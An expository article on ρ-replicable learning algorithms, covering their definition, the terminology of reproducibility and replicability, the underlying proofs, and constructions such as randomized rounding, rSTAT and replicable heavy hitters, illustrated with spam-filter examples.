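# ρ-Replicable Learning Algorithms and Their Relation to Reproducible Experiments

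## Background: learning from samples and repeating a result

A learning algorithm takes in data and returns a rule for making predictions. It is ρ-replicable (ρ is the Greek letter rho) if two runs, using separate samples from the same source and the same internal random choices, return exactly the same rule with probability at least 1 − ρ. Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022) introduced the notion in *Reproducibility in Learning*, in response to a long-running worry across the sciences that many published findings do not hold up when somebody repeats the study. The name comes from that worry, but ρ-replicability is a mathematical property of an algorithm and is established by proof, whereas experimental scientists learn whether a finding replicates by repeating the study.

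### Learning from a sample

Suppose someone marks a few hundred emails as spam or not spam and gives them to a program, which returns a filter for sorting new emails. The marked emails are the training data, or the sample. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014) describes a sample as a finite sequence of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₘ, yₘ), where, in this example, each x is an email and each y is its label. The book calls the program's output a predictor, a hypothesis or a classifier. Theorists mostly use "hypothesis", by which they mean the filter itself, not a scientific conjecture.

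A program could memorise the examples it is given. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a filter that stores every email a user has marked as spam, throws away any new email that matches one of them, and lets everything else through. It classifies every stored email correctly but misses a spam message that differs from a stored one by a single word.

To draw conclusions about future emails from a sample, the theory usually assumes that all emails come from a fixed probability distribution, which gives every possible email and its label a probability of appearing that never changes. Each email in the sample is drawn separately from this distribution, and no draw affects another. Statisticians call such draws i.i.d., for independent and identically distributed. Real emails are neither independent, since a spam campaign sends thousands of near-copies in one afternoon, nor identically distributed,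 since spammers change their wording from year to year. The definition of ρ-replicability nevertheless depends on this assumption.

The risk of a filter is the probability that it errs on a new email from the distribution. We can't observe the risk directly, but we can compute the empirical risk, which is the filter's error rate on the sample. The memorising filter has zero empirical risk, but its risk is roughly the share of spam in the inbox, because it lets nearly all new spam through.

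In 1984 Leslie Valiant formalized the aim of low risk as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. Bun, Gaboardi and colleagues (2023), in *Stability is Stable*, define it with two small numbers, α and β. Suppose that one filter in a fixed class of candidates labels every email correctly. An algorithm is an (α, β)-accurate PAC learner for the class if, for every distribution of emails and every choice of correct candidate, it has probability at least 1 − β of returning a hypothesis with risk at most α. Agnostic learning, a harder version, drops the assumption of a perfect candidate and requires a risk within α of the lowest in the class. An algorithm's sample complexity is the number of examples it needs to meet such a guarantee.

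A small example shows how to compute a sufficient sample size. Suppose the class has one filter for each of 1,000 words, and each filter marks an email as spam exactly when the email contains its word. Suppose also that the filter for "prize" has zero risk. The learner goes through the words in alphabetical order and returns the first filter that makes no mistake on the sample. A filter with risk above α makes no mistake on m independent emails with probability at most $(1-\alpha)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\alpha m}$. There are fewer than 1,000 such filters, so the probability that at least one of them makes no mistake on the sample is below $1000\,e^{-\alpha m}$. This bound is at most β once m reaches $\ln(1000/\beta)/\alpha$. For α = 0.05 and β = 0.01, 231 emails are enough.

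This guarantee does not determine which filter the learner returns. Suppose that "claim" appears in almost the same emails as "prize", so that its filter errs on only 0.3% of emails, and that the filters for all other words err so often that a sample of 231 emails practically always contains an error by each of them. The chance that the sample contains no error by the "claim" filter is $0.997^{231}$, almost exactly one half. In that case the learner returns "claim", which comes earlier in the alphabet; otherwise it returns "prize". Two people who run the same program on separate samples therefore get different filters about half of the time, although each practically always gets a filter that is right on at least 99.7% of emails.

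Many learning algorithms also make random choices. Training a neural network, for example, usually starts from random numbers and goes through the examples in random order. A computer generates these choices from a starting number called the random seed, and the same seed always gives the same choices. Suppose the toy learner shuffles its word list before going through it, and the seed determines the shuffle. If the two people use unrelated seeds, each gets "claim" with probability 1/4 (the shuffle must put it ahead of "prize", and the sample must fail to expose it), so their filters differ with probability 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8. If they agree on a seed beforehand, their filters differ only when the common shuffle puts "claim" first and exactly one of the two samples exposes it, which has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. A shared seed therefore reduces disagreement even though the data are new,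 but bringing it close to zero also requires an algorithm designed to make good use of the seed.

### Same file, same score, same conclusion

Whether the two people got "the same result" depends on what is compared. Their filters may differ, with one looking for "claim" and the other for "prize". Even then, their scores nearly agree, since on a test of 1,000 fresh emails "claim" makes about three mistakes and "prize" makes none. And if they wanted to know whether a one-word filter beats memorising, both reach the same conclusion.

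Papers on machine learning often don't specify what they mean by reproducing a result. In *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research*, Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues (2024) object that readers cannot always tell whether "results" means the algorithm's output or the conclusions drawn from it. They adopt a scheme from the computer scientist Odd Erik Gundersen. An experiment is outcome reproducible if a repeat gives the same or an adequately similar outcome. It is analysis reproducible if the outcome may differ but the same analysis still applies, and interpretation reproducible if only the interpretation of the evidence has to agree. The two spam filters do well on that scale. ρ-replicability is stricter than outcome reproducibility because a repeat counts as a success only if the second run returns the identical hypothesis.

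Gundersen also distinguishes reproducing an experiment from corroborating a theory, and Albertoni, Colantonio and colleagues (2023) adopt this distinction in *Reproducibility of Machine Learning*. On this view, people can reproduce an experiment but not a theory, which can only gain support from new evidence. A third person who found, with quite different software, that one-word filters beat memorising would be corroborating the claim.

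Identical files are hard to get even when nothing about the study changes. In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) reviewed 101 papers on scientific rigour in the field. They count the random seed among the simple things that researchers must control to reproduce their own numbers. But hardware and software differ in how they round during calculations, so the same code, data and seed may still give slightly different numbers on another machine. The theory of replicable algorithms generally ignores these rounding differences and treats the output as an exact function of the sample and the seed.

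### Repeatability, reproducibility and replicability

Two sets of definitions matter most for what follows. The first is from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that attaches badges to articles when other people have checked the work behind them. Its current wording dates from the notice *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020). ACM uses "artifacts" to mean digital objects, such as code and data, that authors create for a study or generate during it. The second set is from *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), written by a US National Academies committee that the National Science Foundation, as directed by Congress, asked to define the terms.

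| Term | ACM, version 1.1 | National Academies |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Same team, same setup: researchers can reliably repeat their own computation. | A term from the science of measurement: how close the readings of one operator lie, with the same equipment and in quick succession. |
| Reproducibility | Different team, same setup: an independent group gets the same result with the authors' own artifacts. | Consistent results from the same input data, code, methods and conditions of analysis. |
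| Replicability | Different team, different setup: an independent group gets the same result with artifacts of its own making. | Consistent results across studies of one scientific question, each with its own data. |

ACM classifies a repeated study by who did the work and whose tools they used, while the National Academies classify it by which data were used, so the two schemes can disagree. If a laboratory repeats its own study on new patients, the Academies count this as an attempted replication because they allow the same investigators in the same lab, but ACM requires a different team. The Academies also expect a reproduction to match the original almost bit for bit in many cases, whereas one study may replicate another to a greater or lesser degree. Comparing the two studies' results must allow for the uncertainty in what they measure.

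Readers can't safely assume either set of meanings in older work. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, traces the phrase "reproducible research" to the geophysicist Jon Claerbout, whose group at Stanford used it in a 1992 conference paper. Claerbout wanted a finished article to come with its data and programs, so that a colleague could rebuild the figures with a single command. In 2006 the biostatistician Roger Peng and co-workers reserved "replication" for independent studies with new data. In 2009 Chris Drummond swapped the two words' meanings in a workshop paper at a machine learning conference, with little justification beyond saying that it seemed reasonable, and a number of authors followed. Political scientists tended to use "replication" for both. Barba found that Claerbout and Peng's usage was predominant, but ACM chose the opposite for its first badge definitions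 in 2016.

In 2020, after discussions with the National Information Standards Organization, ACM swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated". It kept its other definitions, including that of repeatability. It did not change articles that already had badges, so a "Results Replicated" badge from 2019 means the same as a "Results Reproduced" badge today. ACM still uses the 2020 version, and ETAPS, a group of European conferences on software, bases its own badges on it.

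### How an algorithm came to be "replicable"

Impagliazzo and colleagues begin their 2022 paper with the replication crisis. They note, for example, that the biotechnology company Amgen could confirm only 6 of 53 landmark cancer studies. They consider selective reporting a main cause. Researchers now have so many ways to generate, screen and analyse data that they can try many combinations and publish the one with the most striking result, which may be due entirely to chance.

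Machine learning results can also be hard to reproduce. A trained model's performance can depend on the seed and on the hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, and it can drop when someone uses different values from those in the published paper. Raff and colleagues cite a well-known example from reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards. When Peter Henderson and co-workers replicated recent results in that field in 2018, they found that details such as the seed and the scale of the rewards significantly changed how large the improvements appeared.

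Conferences responded with workshops and reproducibility challenges, and encouraged authors to share their code. Those measures address how people collect and report results, while Impagliazzo and colleagues set out to study reproducibility "as a property of algorithms themselves". With the spam filter, better reporting lets a second person rerun the program on the first person's emails and get "claim" again. But the program could still return "prize" when the second person runs it on new emails, and preventing that requires a different algorithm.

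They called their property "reproducibility". They later explained in a footnote on the title page that this conflicted with ACM's guidance, which they had been "regrettably unaware" of, and that they would write "replicability" from then on. All four also co-wrote *Stability is Stable* with Bun and others, and that paper gives the reason for the change. As they read ACM and the National Academies, both define reproducibility in terms of the same input data, but the guarantee concerns two different samples, so they describe it as a specific type of replicability.

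The new name fits the National Academies' definition better than ACM's. The second team collects its own data, as the Academies require, but it runs the first team's algorithm with the first team's seed, and ACM's replication badge is for groups that develop their artifacts independently. Neither body requires identical output for replication. Raff and colleagues address the mismatch by classifying the notion as "theoretical replicability", separate from empirical replicability, in which a team writes its own code and checks whether it gets the published result.

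The name has lasted nonetheless. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) gives the 2022 definition under the heading "Replicability", and *Strictly Replicable Realizable Learning* (2026) uses the same word for two runs on independent samples with one public seed. Earlier papers use "ρ-reproducible" for the same mathematical object. Even Bun and colleagues keep the old word in one place, where they restate the original definition.

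## The definition of ρ-replicability

Write A(S; r) for the output that an algorithm A returns on the sample S with the seed r. The algorithm is ρ-replicable if, for every distribution D of the data,

$$\Pr_{S_1,\,S_2,\,r}\big[A(S_1;r)=A(S_2;r)\big]\;\ge\;1-\rho .$$

Here S₁ and S₂ are samples of the same size whose examples are all drawn independently from D, and the seed r is a string of random bits independent of both samples. The formula comes from Impagliazzo and colleagues, and Bun and colleagues made the phrase "for every distribution" explicit. The probability is over both samples and the seed. A smaller ρ gives a stronger guarantee. At ρ = 0.01, a second team that reuses the seed on new data from D has at least a 99% chance of getting the first team's output.

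### What the formula requires

Lei (2024), one of the four people who introduced the notion, explains in the dissertation *Replicable Learning Algorithms* that two runs can be expected to agree only because their samples come from the same distribution. The formula therefore gives no guarantee to a second team whose emails come from another country or a later year, or whose data somebody has tampered with. Independence within each sample lets theorists prove that an average over the sample is close to the true average, and proofs of replicability use such bounds.

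Lei suggests thinking of a randomised algorithm as a collection of deterministic algorithms, one for each seed. Drawing r picks one of them, and both teams run it. Since r is independent of the data, nobody may choose a seed to suit a sample they have seen. The formula also averages over seeds, so an algorithm can satisfy it even if a few seeds work badly.

The two outputs must be exactly equal, so two email filters that disagree about even one possible email are different outputs, even if that email has probability zero. Lei also requires the outputs to have the same representation, so two differently written programs that sort every email alike would count as different. (No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave alike on all inputs.) *Strictly Replicable Realizable Learning* compares functions instead of their descriptions, so it would count those two programs as equal.

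A definition that tolerated small differences would be easier to satisfy, but Lei points out that approximate equality need not be transitive. A may be close to B and B close to C while A and C are too far apart. Bun and colleagues contrast replicability with definitions of stability that compare only the distributions of outputs. An algorithm that ignores its data and answers by tossing a fair coin has the same output distribution on every sample, yet two tosses differ half of the time. Requiring exact equality does limit what can be learned. Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye (2025) note in *Approximate Replicability in Learning* that no algorithm can replicably learn even a threshold, the cut-off on a line that separates positive from negative examples, and they study versions that allow inexact agreement.

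The definition requires the same ρ to hold for every distribution, and this matters as much as requiring the two outputs to be equal. The toy spam learner shows why. It shuffles 1,000 words and returns the first one whose filter makes no mistake on 231 emails. When "prize" had a single close rival, two runs with a shared shuffle differed with probability 1/4. Suppose instead that "prize" has 300 close rivals, and that each rival's filter errs on its own random 0.3% of emails. Each rival then makes no mistake on a given sample about half of the time. With so many rivals, the first word in the shuffled list that makes no mistake on at least one of the two samples is almost never "prize". If this rival makes no mistake on either sample, which happens with probability (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3, both runs return it. Otherwise they return different filters, so the two runs now differ about two-thirds of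 the time. The learner, its accuracy guarantee and its shared seed are unchanged, but the smallest ρ that covers both distributions is at least about 0.66.

### Accuracy is a separate requirement

A program that ignores the emails satisfies the formula with ρ = 0, whether it always returns the "prize" filter or uses the seed to pick a word. Replicability alone therefore does not make a learner useful, so theorems about replicable learning also require accuracy. In *Strictly Replicable Realizable Learning*, for instance, a learner must, on every allowed distribution, meet the PAC requirement of low risk and return equal outputs in two runs except with probability ρ. These requirements are in tension because the learner's output must depend on the distribution, which it has access to only through its sample, but hardly on which sample it gets.

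Many ordinary procedures are accurate but not replicable. Suppose two teams each measure the heights of 1,000 randomly chosen people and report the average. If height varies continuously, the probability that the two averages are equal is zero, so the procedure is not ρ-replicable for any ρ below 1. Larger samples tend to bring the averages closer together, but the probability that they are equal remains zero.

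Lei uses average height to introduce the remedy. The last digits of an average reflect the sample more than the population, so the teams can round them away. Suppose heights have a standard deviation of 7 cm, the true mean is 170.0 cm, and both teams round to the nearest centimetre. With 1,000 people each, the averages have a standard error of about 0.22 cm and the rounded results differ about 5% of the time. With 10,000 people each, the rounded results almost never differ. But if the true mean is 170.5 cm, which is a rounding boundary, each team's average is equally likely to fall on either side, and the rounded results differ half the time no matter how many people the teams measure. Since the teams don't know the mean, they cannot place the boundaries safely in advance.

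### Why a fixed rule fails

The problem with rounding at 170.5 cm affects every deterministic rule that has to distinguish between distributions that change continuously from one to another. A coin example is enough to prove this.

Someone tosses a coin n times to decide whether it favours heads or tails. Let p be the coin's probability of heads. The rule must answer "heads" with probability at least 1 − β if p is 0.6 or more, and "tails" with probability at least 1 − β if p is 0.4 or less, for some β below 1/2. Between 0.4 and 0.6 either answer is acceptable. A deterministic rule assigns an answer to each sequence s of tosses, so the probability that it answers "heads" is

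$$g(p)=\sum_{s\,:\,A(s)=\text{heads}} p^{h(s)}(1-p)^{\,n-h(s)},$$

where h(s) is the number of heads in s. This is a polynomial in p and therefore continuous. It is at most β at p = 0.4 and at least 1 − β at p = 0.6, so somewhere in between there is a bias p* with g(p*) = 1/2. Two independent series of tosses of that coin lead to different answers with probability 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2. Every accurate deterministic rule thus has ρ ≥ 1/2, whatever the number of tosses. More tosses narrow the range of troublesome coins but cannot eliminate it.

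Either answer is acceptable for the coin with bias p*, but the two series of tosses don't reliably give the same one. For coins outside the gap, a researcher could count heads and go with the majority, and this would be replicable because both series give the correct answer except with probability 2β. But the definition also covers coins inside the gap, and the researcher doesn't know before tossing a coin whether its bias lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

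Random choices do not help if the two teams make them separately, because averaging over them leaves g(p) a polynomial and the same argument applies. A shared seed helps because each seed can have its own critical bias. For a coin with bias p, the teams have a substantial chance of disagreeing only for the few seeds whose critical bias is near p.

There must be enough seeds for this to work. *Strictly Replicable Realizable Learning* includes a lower bound on their number, for a learner that labels just two points, and the same steps work for the coin. By Markov's inequality, at most a 2β share of the seeds can give "heads" a probability of 1/2 or less at p = 0.6, and at most a 2β share can give it 1/2 or more at p = 0.4. All the other seeds, a share of at least 1 − 4β, have a critical bias in between. If one of them has probability w, then at its critical bias it alone causes disagreement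 with probability w/2, so w can be at most 2ρ. With K seeds in all, it follows that

$$K\;\ge\;\frac{1-4\beta}{2\rho}.$$

For β = ρ = 0.01, the algorithm needs at least 48 seeds, and so at least six random bits. Randomised rounding, the standard way to build replicable algorithms, spreads the critical points over the seeds, which requires extra data.

The argument depends on a continuous path from one distribution to another. Without one, a deterministic learner can succeed. Suppose the learner knows how often each email occurs and only has to find which of finitely many filters labels them. There are then finitely many possible distributions, with gaps between them. *Strictly Replicable Realizable Learning* gives a deterministic learner for this case that is accurate and, with enough data, attains any ρ above zero.

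### Canonical outputs and good seeds

For a replicable algorithm, most seeds lead to one output that nearly every sample produces. Impagliazzo and colleagues turn this into a second form of the definition. Call a seed r η-good for the distribution D if there is a single output Z_r with

$$\Pr_{S}\big[A(S;r)=Z_r\big]\;\ge\;1-\eta .$$

Z_r is the canonical output for seed r. It depends on D and r but not on the sample, so two teams with different seeds can have different canonical outputs that are both accurate. The algorithm is (η, ν)-replicable if, for every D, at least a 1 − ν fraction of seeds are η-good.

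With the single rival, the spam learner picks "prize" on every sample if the shuffle puts "prize" ahead of "claim", so the seed is 0-good. If "claim" comes first, the learner picks each of the two filters half of the time, and the seed is not η-good for any η below 1/2. Each order comes from half of the seeds, so on this distribution the learner satisfies the two-parameter condition with η = 0 and ν = 1/2.

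One can pass from two parameters to one by counting the ways in which a pair of runs can fail. The common seed is not η-good with probability at most ν, and in that case assume the worst, that the outputs differ. If the seed is good, each run misses Z_r with probability at most η, so at least one of them misses it with probability at most 2η. In all other cases both runs return Z_r. Hence

$$\rho\;\le\;2\eta+\nu .$$

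For the spam learner, the bound on the probability that two runs disagree is 1/2, but the actual probability is 1/4, because the runs agree half of the time even with a bad seed.

For the converse, fix a seed and let q_z be the probability that a run returns the output z. Two runs agree with probability

$$\sum_z q_z^2\;\le\;\max_z q_z\cdot\sum_z q_z\;=\;\max_z q_z .$$

If the seed is not η-good, the largest q_z is below 1 − η, and the two runs differ with probability greater than η. So if a fraction b of the seeds is not η-good, the two runs differ with probability at least bη over all seeds. This probability is at most ρ, so b ≤ ρ/η. Setting η = ρ/ν gives b ≤ ν. A ρ-replicable algorithm is therefore (ρ/ν, ν)-replicable for every ν from ρ up to 1.

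With ρ = 0.01 and ν = 0.1, for example, at least 90% of seeds have a canonical output that appears at least 90% of the time. Converting back to ρ-replicability gives a weaker guarantee than the original. Substituting η = 0.1 and ν = 0.1 into the first bound gives only ρ ≤ 0.3, and the best choice of ν improves this to $2\sqrt{2\rho}$, or about 0.28. Impagliazzo and colleagues therefore call the two forms qualitatively the same, with parameters that may differ by polynomial factors.

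The second form distinguishes situations that can have the same ρ. When ρ = 0.01, it may be that 1% of seeds are useless and the rest always give their canonical output, or that every seed has a canonical output that appears 99.5% of the time. The difference matters to a team that has already published its seed. In the first case, the seed works either for everyone or for practically no one. In the second, each new team separately runs a small risk of getting a different output.

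### Agreement among many teams

The definition compares two runs, but a published result may attract many. Suppose k teams each collect their own sample and all use the same seed. Compare every later team with team one. Each of these k − 1 comparisons fails with probability at most ρ, so the probability that any of them fails is at most (k − 1)ρ. If none fails, every output equals team one's, and all the outputs therefore equal each other. All k runs match with probability at least

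$$1-(k-1)\rho .$$

Ten teams at ρ = 0.01 all agree with probability at least 0.91.

This count relies on exact equality. With approximate agreement, nine successful comparisons with team one would not settle the other 36 pairs, and bounding the failure of each of the 45 pairs separately would guarantee a probability of only 0.55 that all ten teams agree. The true probability is often above 0.91. If 1% of the seeds are useless and the rest are perfect, all ten teams agree with probability 0.99. If every seed gives its canonical output 99.5% of the time, they agree with probability about 0.95.

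### Public and private randomness

So far the teams have shared all the random bits. They could instead share only a public part of the seed and let each run draw a fresh private part. Impagliazzo and colleagues also define replicability for this case, and show that making the private part public never lowers the probability of agreement.

Fix the public part. For each value R of the private part, let $q_R$ be the vector that lists the probability of every output over the choice of sample. If both runs use the same R, they agree with probability $\sum_Z q_R(Z)^2$, which is the squared length $\|q_R\|^2$. If they use separate values R and R′, they agree with probability $\sum_Z q_R(Z)\,q_{R'}(Z)$, the inner product of the two vectors. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality an inner product is at most the product of the lengths, and R and R′ are independent, so

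$$\mathbb{E}_{R,R'}\langle q_R,q_{R'}\rangle\;\le\;\big(\mathbb{E}_R\|q_R\|\big)^2\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_R\|q_R\|^2 .$$

The last step holds because the square of an average is never more than the average of the squares. The left side is the probability of agreement with separate private parts, and the right side is the probability with a shared one.

For example, the two runs of the spam learner with the single rival agree with probability 3/4 if the teams share the shuffle, but only 5/8 if they shuffle separately.

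A designer who only wants agreement may therefore make everything public. Keeping the public part small is still useful, because somebody has to store it or send it. *Strictly Replicable Realizable Learning* describes a learner for an arbitrary yes-or-no labelling of d points, given n examples. Its shared seed is short, growing only with log d, log log n and log(1/ρ), but the learner uses a table of outputs whose size bound is exponential in d.

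### Where the definition came from

Lei recalls that the idea began as a technical tool for a secondary result in a 2021 conference paper on boosting, a way of combining weak predictors into a strong one. Impagliazzo and colleagues isolated the definition in a short workshop paper the same year and credited it to the study of pseudodeterministic algorithms.

That study concerns problems with many correct answers. A program that needs a large prime number can guess numbers at random and test them, but each run is likely to end with a different prime. Dixon, Pavan and colleagues (2022) use this example to explain the field's motivation: a fast deterministic test for primes exists, but they knew of no deterministic algorithm for generating them. Gat and Goldwasser (2011), in *Probabilistic Search Algorithms with Unique Answers and Their Cryptographic Applications*, proposed a compromise, which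 they called a Bellagio algorithm. It makes random choices, runs in polynomial time on average, and still produces one particular correct answer with high probability. In the later formal version, two runs on the same input x with separate random strings must satisfy

$$\Pr_{r_1,r_2}\big[A(x,r_1)=A(x,r_2)\big]\;\ge\;2/3 .$$

The definition of pseudodeterminism clearly resembles the ρ-replicability formula, but it fixes the input across the two runs and draws fresh random bits, whereas ρ-replicability fixes the random bits and draws a fresh sample.

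The closest precursor is Grossman and Liu (2018), *Reproducibility and Pseudo-Determinism in Log-Space*. They study programs with too little memory to hold their own output. Such a program can print a path through a network but may be unable to print the same path again, since a second run with new random bits may find another. They design the program so that its output almost always depends on only a few of its random bits, which they call influential. The program stores those bits and uses them to regenerate the path. Their definition requires that, for at least half of all choices of the influential bits, one valid output appears with probability at least 2/3 over the remaining bits. Replacing the remaining bits with a random sample gives the two-parameter form with η = 1/3 and ν = 1/2. The remedy for the coin also has a precedent in their work. Their program estimates by simulation how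 likely a random walk is to reach its goal, and it picks a threshold at random so that the output hardly depends on the bits used in the simulation.

Impagliazzo and colleagues also drew on Goldreich's *Multi-pseudodeterministic algorithms* (2025), which first circulated in 2019. It allows a bounded number of canonical answers for each input instead of one. Similarly, some versions of replicability use no shared seed and accept a short list of outputs.

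Ghazi, Kumar and Manurangsi (2021) reached an equivalent definition in *User-Level Private Learning via Correlated Sampling* while studying how a group of users, each with their own sample, can learn a hypothesis together without exposing any one user's data. In their approach, each user computes a hypothesis separately, and a privacy-preserving vote selects the most frequent one. This works with few users if nearly all of them find the same hypothesis. An existing property, global stability, was too weak to ensure this. It requires that some fixed hypothesis appear with probability at least η′ over the sample, with no shared seed. The best-known general construction achieved only an η′ that shrinks exponentially as the hypothesis class becomes more complex, so most votes would have gone to hypotheses that no other user had found.

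Ghazi and colleagues therefore gave all users the same random string and called the result pseudo-global stability. A learner is (α, β)-accurate and (η′, ν′)-pseudo-globally stable if for every seed r there is a hypothesis h_r, which may depend on the distribution, such that

$$\Pr_r\big[\text{risk}(h_r)\le\alpha\big]\ge 1-\beta
\quad\text{and}\quad
\Pr_r\Big[\Pr_S\big[A(S;r)=h_r\big]\ge\eta'\Big]\ge\nu' .$$

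With η′ = 1 − η and ν′ = 1 − ν, the second condition is (η, ν)-replicability, and h_r is the canonical output. Using the shared string, they could make η′ arbitrarily close to 1. They also remark that no general method can get η′ above 1/2 without the shared string. This is consistent with the coin with bias p*, where each answer has probability exactly 1/2.

The paper's definition differs from that of Impagliazzo and colleagues mainly in that it requires accuracy, so a constant algorithm qualifies only if its one hypothesis is accurate for every distribution. The accuracy condition applies to the canonical hypothesis, not directly to the output of a run. A run returns a hypothesis with risk above α only if the seed is bad, the canonical hypothesis is inaccurate, or the run returns a different hypothesis. The probability that at least one of these happens is at most ν + β + η.

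## How an algorithm is made replicable

Rounding to a fixed grid fails when the true mean lies on a boundary, so replicable algorithms use the shared seed to place the boundaries. Most known constructions extend this idea from single averages to lists, directions in space and hypotheses.

### A grid with a random offset

Many learning algorithms use their data only to estimate averages, such as the share of emails that contain "prize" or the error rate of a filter. Michael Kearns's statistical query model describes such algorithms. A statistical query consists of a function φ, which gives every example a value between 0 and 1, and a tolerance τ. Any number within τ of the mean of φ over the distribution is a correct answer. Impagliazzo and colleagues designed a replicable procedure, rSTAT, that answers one query from a sample. Its other parameters are the desired ρ and a permitted failure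 probability δ, which must be less than ρ/2. It has four steps:

1. Compute the average of φ over the sample.
2. Set the cell width α = 2τ/(ρ + 1 − 2δ).
3. Use the shared seed to pick an offset uniformly between 0 and α, and cut the interval from 0 to 1 at the offset and at every further step of α.
4. Return the midpoint of the cell that contains the average.

To see that the answer is accurate, let

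$$\tau'=\frac{\tau(\rho-2\delta)}{\rho+1-2\delta}.$$

By a Chernoff bound, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true mean, $\ln(2/\delta)/(2\tau'^2)$ examples bring the average within τ′ of the mean except with probability δ. Moving to the midpoint of the cell shifts it by at most α/2. The total error is therefore at most

$$\tau'+\frac{\alpha}{2}=\frac{\tau(\rho-2\delta)+\tau}{\rho+1-2\delta}=\tau .$$

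Two runs with the same seed return different midpoints with probability at most ρ, so the algorithm is ρ-replicable. The chance that either run's average is more than τ′ from the mean is at most 2δ. Otherwise the two averages are at most 2τ′ apart, and the midpoints differ only if a grid line falls between the averages. The grid lines are α apart and their offset is uniform, so this has probability at most 2τ′/α = ρ − 2δ. The two bounds add up to ρ.

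If τ = 0.05, ρ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, then α = 0.1/1.08 ≈ 0.093 and τ′ = 0.05 × 0.08/1.08 ≈ 0.0037, so rSTAT needs about 193,000 examples. Accuracy without replicability would need only about 1,060, because the sample formula could use τ in place of τ′. The chance that a grid line separates two good estimates is at most 0.08, and the chance that either estimate is bad is at most 0.02.

Suppose that 30% of emails contain "prize". Good estimates then lie between 0.2963 and 0.3037. If the seed gives an offset of 0.05, they all fall in the cell from 0.235 to 0.328, and both teams return 0.281. If the seed gives an offset of 0.02, a grid line falls at 0.298. A team that estimates 0.297 then returns 0.251, and a team that estimates 0.301 returns 0.344, so their answers differ even though both are within the tolerance.

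Replicability multiplies the sample size here by (1.08/0.08)² ≈ 182. For small ρ the factor grows like 1/ρ², and Impagliazzo and colleagues prove that no algorithm that draws a fixed number of examples can avoid this growth. The guarantee is conservative because it allows for good estimates that lie 2τ′ apart, or about 0.007, whereas the estimates of two teams with 193,000 emails each typically differ by about 0.001. In the "prize" example, a grid line separates the two teams' estimates only about 1.3% of the time.

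A learning algorithm usually makes many queries, and each may depend on the earlier answers. If it makes k queries, rSTAT can answer each with replicability ρ/k and a separate part of the seed. As long as all answers so far agree, both runs make the same next query, so the probability that their answers ever differ is at most k × ρ/k = ρ. Each answer then needs about k² times as many examples as it would at replicability ρ. *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) notes that any efficient statistical-query algorithm can therefore be made replicable efficiently.

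### Lists with a random cut-off

Suppose a team wants to list every subject line that makes up at least 25% of its mail. One line makes up 32% and another exactly 25%. Estimates for the second line fall above and below 25% about equally often, so two teams using this fixed cut-off disagree about half the time.

A v-heavy hitter of a distribution is an item whose probability is at least v. The algorithm rHeavyHitters, also by Impagliazzo and colleagues, uses the shared seed to pick a cut-off v′ uniformly between v − ε and v + ε, say between 20% and 30%. Both teams list both subject lines if v′ is 22%, and only the first if it is 28%. They might disagree only if v′ is so close to 25% that their estimates may fall on opposite sides of v′.

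The algorithm first draws $Q_1=\ln\!\big(6/(\rho(v-\varepsilon))\big)/(v-\varepsilon)$ examples and treats every item drawn as a candidate. The candidates include every (v − ε)-heavy hitter except with probability ρ/6. The algorithm then draws a fresh, much larger sample and estimates each candidate's probability to within ρε/(3Q₁), again except with probability ρ/6. Finally, it drops every candidate whose estimate is below v′. Either sampling step can fail in either run, so the probability of any sampling failure is at most 4 × ρ/6 = 2ρ/3. Both runs use the same v′, which is too close to the probability of a heavy hitter with probability at most ρ/3. In all other cases, both runs return exactly the v′-heavy hitters.

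Up to logarithmic factors, the number of examples grows as $1/(\rho^2\varepsilon^2(v-\varepsilon)^2)$ and does not depend on the number of possible items. The constants are large. For v = 0.25, ε = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, the first sample has 29 emails, and the formula for the second gives about 12 billion, mainly because the proof requires every estimate to be correct to within about 0.00006. The sample sizes were chosen to keep the proof clean, without trying to find the smallest that would suffice.

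Any statistical-query algorithm for heavy hitters needs a number of queries that grows with the logarithm of the number of possible items, so rHeavyHitters achieves something that rSTAT alone cannot. A stronger example is learning parities, functions that label a string of bits by whether the number of ones in some hidden set of positions is odd. No efficient statistical-query algorithm learns parities from uniformly random strings, but Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, can. It is replicable without any rounding because enough random strings almost always leave exactly one solution.

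A grid of fixed width does not work for medians, because half of the distribution may lie inside one cell. Impagliazzo and colleagues instead write the possible values as d-bit numbers and look for an opening string of bits shared by roughly a quarter to three quarters of the draws. Either the smallest or the largest number with that opening is a rough median. To find the right length for the opening, the algorithm solves another median problem over only d possible lengths, which it solves the same way. It also replaces the original draws with medians of small samples, since even a rough median of these medians is a good median of the original distribution. For 64-bit numbers there are at most five levels of this recursion, but each multiplies the sample bound by about 3/τ², which is 300 at τ = 0.1.

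A replicable median is useful whenever the correct answers to a problem form an interval. If an ordinary algorithm is right more than half of the time, a team can run it many times and return the replicable median of its answers.

### Rounding in many dimensions

Suppose d numbers describe each email. A halfspace multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and labels the email by the sign of the total. The weights form a vector w, and a flat boundary separates emails with opposite labels. The distribution has margin θ if, after scaling every email's vector of numbers to length 1, none lies closer than θ to the boundary.

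A simple learner flips the sign of every example with a negative label, scales all the examples to length 1 and adds them up. The direction of the sum predicts labels somewhat better than chance. With unlimited data, its advantage over chance is at least θ/2. The sum changes with the sample, however, so a replicable version must round it to one of a discrete set of vectors. In the version by Impagliazzo and colleagues, sampling error and rounding together reduce the advantage by at most half, which leaves at least θ/4.

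The first rounding scheme shifts a grid of unit cubes by a random amount in each direction and moves every vector to the centre of its cube. If two vectors are a distance s apart, each of their d coordinates differs by at most s, so the chance that they fall in different cubes is at most ds. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality improves this bound to $\sqrt{d}\,s$. The scheme is fast, but in high dimensions the two teams need very precise estimates.

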